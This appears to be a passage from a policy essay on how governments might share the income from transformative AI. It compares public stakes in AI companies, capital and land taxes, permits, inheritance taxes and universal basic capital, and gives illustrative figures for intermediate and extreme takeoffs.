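### The wrong companies

Even if owners keep their rights, AI laboratories might not earn much of the income in an extreme takeoff. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes an economy in which instructions and the machines that carry them out are useless without each other. A company can copy AI software onto every suitable machine, so once software can do all the thinking, chips and robots become the scarce part. In the long run, their owners receive nearly all the income in this economy, and the share that goes to AI software tends towards zero.

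The paper gives no numbers, but the standard production function can illustrate the effect. Suppose physical capital starts with 40 percent of income and thinking with 60 percent, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. The number of machines then grows a hundredfold, while the amount of thinking grows ten thousandfold. Because there is now 100 times as much thinking per machine, the ratio of capital's income to thinking's income rises by a factor of 100 at this elasticity. It goes from 40 to 60 to 4,000 to 60, which gives physical capital 98.5 percent of income.

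Software's share of income could soar until hardware becomes scarce. The paper also expects that share to fall towards zero if AI automates only some essential tasks, because human work is then the scarce input. In either kind of takeoff, stock in a company that owned only software would provide only temporary income.

AI companies own more than software, but they do not always own the computers they use. Anthropic, for example, gets much of its computing power through long-term contracts with other companies. A public fund that held only Anthropic's shares could therefore miss most of the income from chips, power stations and land.

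This prediction may be wrong for two reasons. First, the paper assumes that owners of software and machines are paid roughly according to what each adds to output, but if only one company had software good enough to run the world's robots, it could charge their owners almost everything the robots earned. Second, the laboratories could use their early profits to buy machines, so they would already own hardware when it became scarce.

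A fund could also sell some AI shares while they were expensive and buy shares in utilities, mines, landowners and robot makers. The argument is therefore much stronger against a dividend from a few AI laboratories than against a broad public wealth fund.

A government could also tax scarce resources directly. Besides land, Korinek and Lockwood mention radio frequencies, satellite orbits, deposits of rare earths and datasets that nobody can recreate. Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it, whereas taxing machines discourages people from building them. But the tax can't raise more than the resources earn. If an acre rents for $1,000 a year and the tax is $1,100, nobody will want to own it. If resource owners receive 5 percent of American income, even a 100 percent tax on that income would pay each person at most $4,600 a year at today's output.

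### A fixed stake beside growing fortunes

A one-time transfer of shares can shrink relative to private fortunes. Suppose a public fund starts with 5 percent of a country's capital and private owners have the other 95 percent. All capital earns 25 percent a year, and the private owners reinvest everything they earn.

| What the fund does | Fund's share of all capital after 30 years | Growth of the fund |
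|---|---|---|
| Pays out all its income | Less than 0.01% | None |
| Pays out 5% of its value each year | 1.5% | 240-fold |
| Pays out 5% and receives a 1% yearly tax on private capital | 18% | 2,500-fold |

In the second row, people become much richer, since their yearly payment also grows 240-fold. But their fund loses most of its weight in the economy and most of its voting power as a shareholder. A small yearly tax does much more than the original gift of shares, because it takes part of private fortunes as they grow. Altman's 2021 plan has this advantage over the one-time transfer in Sanders's bill. The table assumes that the tax doesn't make owners save less or leave.

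Trammell and Patel go further than a flat 1 percent. They argue that once AI can fully replace labour, essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality would be a global tax on capital, or on the income from it, at rates that rise steeply with a person's wealth.

They accept that such a tax would slow growth, because once growth comes from machines building more machines, every dollar that owners don't reinvest reduces it. Trammell notes that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, would avoid this because it wouldn't favour spending now over spending later. But if large investors earned higher returns than small ones, ownership would still concentrate until a few people had nearly everything.

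Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily and add to small ones, perhaps beginning with a payment to every baby. People seem to care less about their heirs' spending than about their own, and around half of what they leave is money they kept in case they lived longer. Taxing inheritances should therefore reduce saving by less than taxing people while they are alive.

### Where the machines could go

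The main practical problem with a capital tax is that owners can move their capital abroad. Full automation would make this easier. A factory now needs workers, often with rare skills, and few of them will emigrate just to lower their employer's tax bill. A factory run by robots could operate in an empty desert. With better technology, it might work in international waters or in space, where no country collects taxes.

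Owners can move capital abroad without shipping their existing equipment, by letting it wear out and building the replacements there. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 percent of their value a year. At that rate, an owner who stopped replacing chips in a high-tax country would have about half as much chip capital there after two years.

Countries have sometimes forced tax havens to cooperate. A 2010 American law imposed a 30 percent tax on payments from the United States to foreign banks that didn't report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. This worked partly because the Swiss economy is small compared with the American one. In an extreme takeoff, the country with the lowest tax could attract so many machines that its economy outgrew all the others combined, and they could no longer threaten it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI might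 help governments detect cheating and make binding promises to each other, but they call that hope tenuous.

A public stake has an advantage over a tax when a company moves abroad. A shareholder is still entitled to dividends, as Trammell and Ho point out, while a tax authority may lose its claim. But the owners of new companies could avoid a public stake by starting them in a country that doesn't require one.

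Governments could also base a company's contribution on its sales in their country, a proposal included in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. This would make the contribution harder to avoid, because a company can move its factory more easily than its customers. The approach would work best while people buy most of what companies make. If machines came to sell mainly to other machines, the customers could also move, making the contribution easier to avoid.

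Another proposal would require companies to buy a permit before they build robots or computing equipment, and would distribute the revenue to all citizens. Owners would find the permit fee harder to avoid because they would pay it before the equipment existed. But countries would have to agree to cap their total production and keep the industry in closely monitored zones, which would require at least as much cooperation as a global tax.

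### Too small at first, and later one source among many

A 5 percent public stake in the largest AI companies would pay each American about $100 a year. The next table shows what happens if those companies become twice as valuable in an intermediate takeoff and a hundred times as valuable in an extreme one. It assumes that the fund keeps its 5 percent stake and pays out 5 percent of its value each year, and that prices and population don't change. Output per person rises by 32 percent in the intermediate case, as in the most dramatic scenario from Korinek and colleagues, and twentyfold in the extreme case.

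| | Today | Intermediate takeoff | Extreme takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly AI dividend per person | $100 | $200 | $10,000 |
| Output per person | $92,000 | $122,000 | $1.84 million |
| Dividend as a percentage of output | 0.11% | 0.16% | 0.54% |
| Payment from a 1% tax on all output | $920 | $1,220 | $18,400 |

A claims handler who lost a $100,000 job in the intermediate takeoff would receive $200. Giving the money only to people without work would help, but not enough. In the scenario from Korinek and colleagues, about 18 percent of office workers and professionals, or roughly 19 million people, are unemployed. If they shared the fund's whole $70 billion payout, each would get about $3,700.

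In the extreme takeoff, $10,000 a year would make a real difference to almost anyone who is poor today. But a tax of just over half a percent of output would pay the same amount, and charity or a small private investment might too. The dividend matters less because people could have many other sources of income, even though it is a larger share of output than before.

Ordinary taxes might matter more than the dividend even in the intermediate case. At the tax rates used earlier, government revenue would rise by about $4,100 per American in the most dramatic scenario, roughly twenty times the dividend, while many office workers were losing their jobs.

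A government could try to solve the timing problem by borrowing against the fund's future value. This would make sense if it knew an extreme takeoff was coming, but if AI progress stalled, taxpayers would have to repay the debt from much smaller gains. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which of their scenarios is closest to the truth, but none of those scenarios includes full automation.

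The size of the stake affects this result more than the assumptions about growth do. With half the shares, as in Sanders's bill, all the payments would be ten times as large. The displaced claims handler would get $2,000, still only a small part of the lost pay, and everyone would get $100,000 a year in the extreme case.

### When a public stake could matter most

The other sources of income in an extreme takeoff are only possibilities. A half-percent tax would provide income only if the government introduced it, and people whose work nobody needed would have lost one of their best ways to demand it. Shares the public already owned would pay dividends without a new law, provided the company's other owners couldn't block the payments.

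Korinek and Lockwood describe public shares as a form of insurance. If AI progress stalls, the shares earn modest returns, but people still have their wages. If AI replaces most work, wages fall and people need support most. A tax on wages would then raise the least money, while the shares would probably earn much more.

This insurance is also much cheaper to buy early. At current values, a 5 percent stake in the largest AI companies costs about $2,000 per American. After a hundredfold rise, it would cost about $200,000. Today's prices already include investors' hopes for AI, so the shares are not necessarily a bargain. But people buy fire insurance even though they expect to lose money on it, because it pays out when they would otherwise be ruined.

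### Who could switch off the machines

Public stakes could also give people some control over the machines. Trammell and Ho argue that the debate about sharing AI's gains is mainly about this control, and they rank five policies by how much of it each would give citizens.

| Policy | What citizens could do |
|---|---|
| Private charity | Nothing |
| Universal basic income | Vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies |
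| Public wealth fund | Also use the state's votes as a shareholder, wherever the company operates |
| Universal basic capital | Vote their own shares, without going through the state |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Also shut down or redirect particular machines |

The last policy would give each citizen legal ownership of some equipment and a device to turn it off. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and that a careless version would be very dangerous, since it could be used to destroy important infrastructure. They include it because workers can now stop production by striking, and after full automation people would need another way to do that.

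The order isn't strict. A democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give people more influence than millions of small shareholders who rarely voted. A company can also issue non-voting shares, as Anthropic did for Amazon and Google, so a public stake may bring income but no control.

Trammell and Ho also give reasons to think that control is less important than it seems. Rich countries already pay large sums to people whose work has little market value, especially the elderly. Taxpayers keep this system going partly because each supports laws that punish the others for cheating. The system need not end after full automation. But the comparison is imperfect, because most taxpayers expect to grow old, while the owners of robots might never expect to need a basic income.

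If control does matter, people who received cash could buy it for themselves, as voting shares or perhaps a family farm. Trammell and Ho offer three reasons for the state to provide it anyway:

- People who are used to living on wages may save too little or invest badly.
- Widespread ownership could protect everyone from a few people with armies of drones, so each owner's shares would also benefit the neighbours.
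- A large fund could get better investments and use its votes more cheaply than millions of individuals could.

The second reason is the most specific to an extreme takeoff. It is also the hardest to address by giving people shares, because someone who commands an army of drones may ignore a shareholder vote.

Schneier on Security doubts that public funds would use their shareholder votes well even in normal times. American public pension funds have a legal duty to earn money for their members, which outweighs any intention to run companies in the public interest. The essay would instead use taxes to share the wealth and, separately, publicly run AI models to give private companies democratic competition. A public model could give people some control without a stake in the companies' profits. But to matter in an extreme takeoff, it would need enough chips and power of its own to keep up.

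### Which policies still work after full automation

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares the main proposals by whether each would eventually make ownership and income more equal than having no policy would. It does this for an economy that still needs people for some tasks and for one that doesn't. Every policy in the table except universal basic capital pays out its revenue as a basic income.

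| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital or computing | Unchanged | Lower |
| Permits for computing and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on energy or land | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on AI software or tokens | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The policies rank in the same order in both economies, but the choice between them matters more after full automation. While people still earn wages, those wages limit how unequal incomes can become. Without wages, the distribution of income depends almost entirely on who owns capital, so a policy that doesn't redistribute capital or the income from it does very little to reduce inequality.

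The token tax comes last because it applies to software, whose share of income eventually disappears. In the short run it could reduce inequality more than a capital tax, since ownership of AI companies is highly concentrated. A government might therefore use it for some years and then replace it.

These results show only the direction of each effect. By design, the paper leaves out how people save and how companies compete, so it can't show how large a tax or a fund would have to be. For example, a universal basic capital scheme that covered only 1 percent of the capital would still rank first in the table, even though it would achieve almost nothing.

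Korinek and Lockwood order the taxes differently because they also count the damage taxes do to investment. While people still consume most of what the economy produces, they would rely mainly on consumption taxes, including taxes on AI services that households buy, and would generally avoid taxing the computing and robots that businesses use. Once AI uses most of the output for its own purposes, they would switch to taxing capital. Governments could adapt existing corporate taxes to do this, but the changes would have to be major, because companies can now deduct so much for equipment and interest that the normal return on capital often goes untaxed.

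A basic income also has to rise with the income from capital. If it stayed at $1,000 while output grew twentyfold, it would fall from about 1.1 percent of output per person to 0.05 percent. The capital owners who paid for it would have a reason to lobby for slow increases. Universal basic capital avoids a yearly argument over increases because the payments grow with the capital people own.

But it works only if people can't sell their shares or collect other people's. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might even have to limit how much of their capital people spend each year, so that nobody uses up the assets they and their descendants will have to live on.
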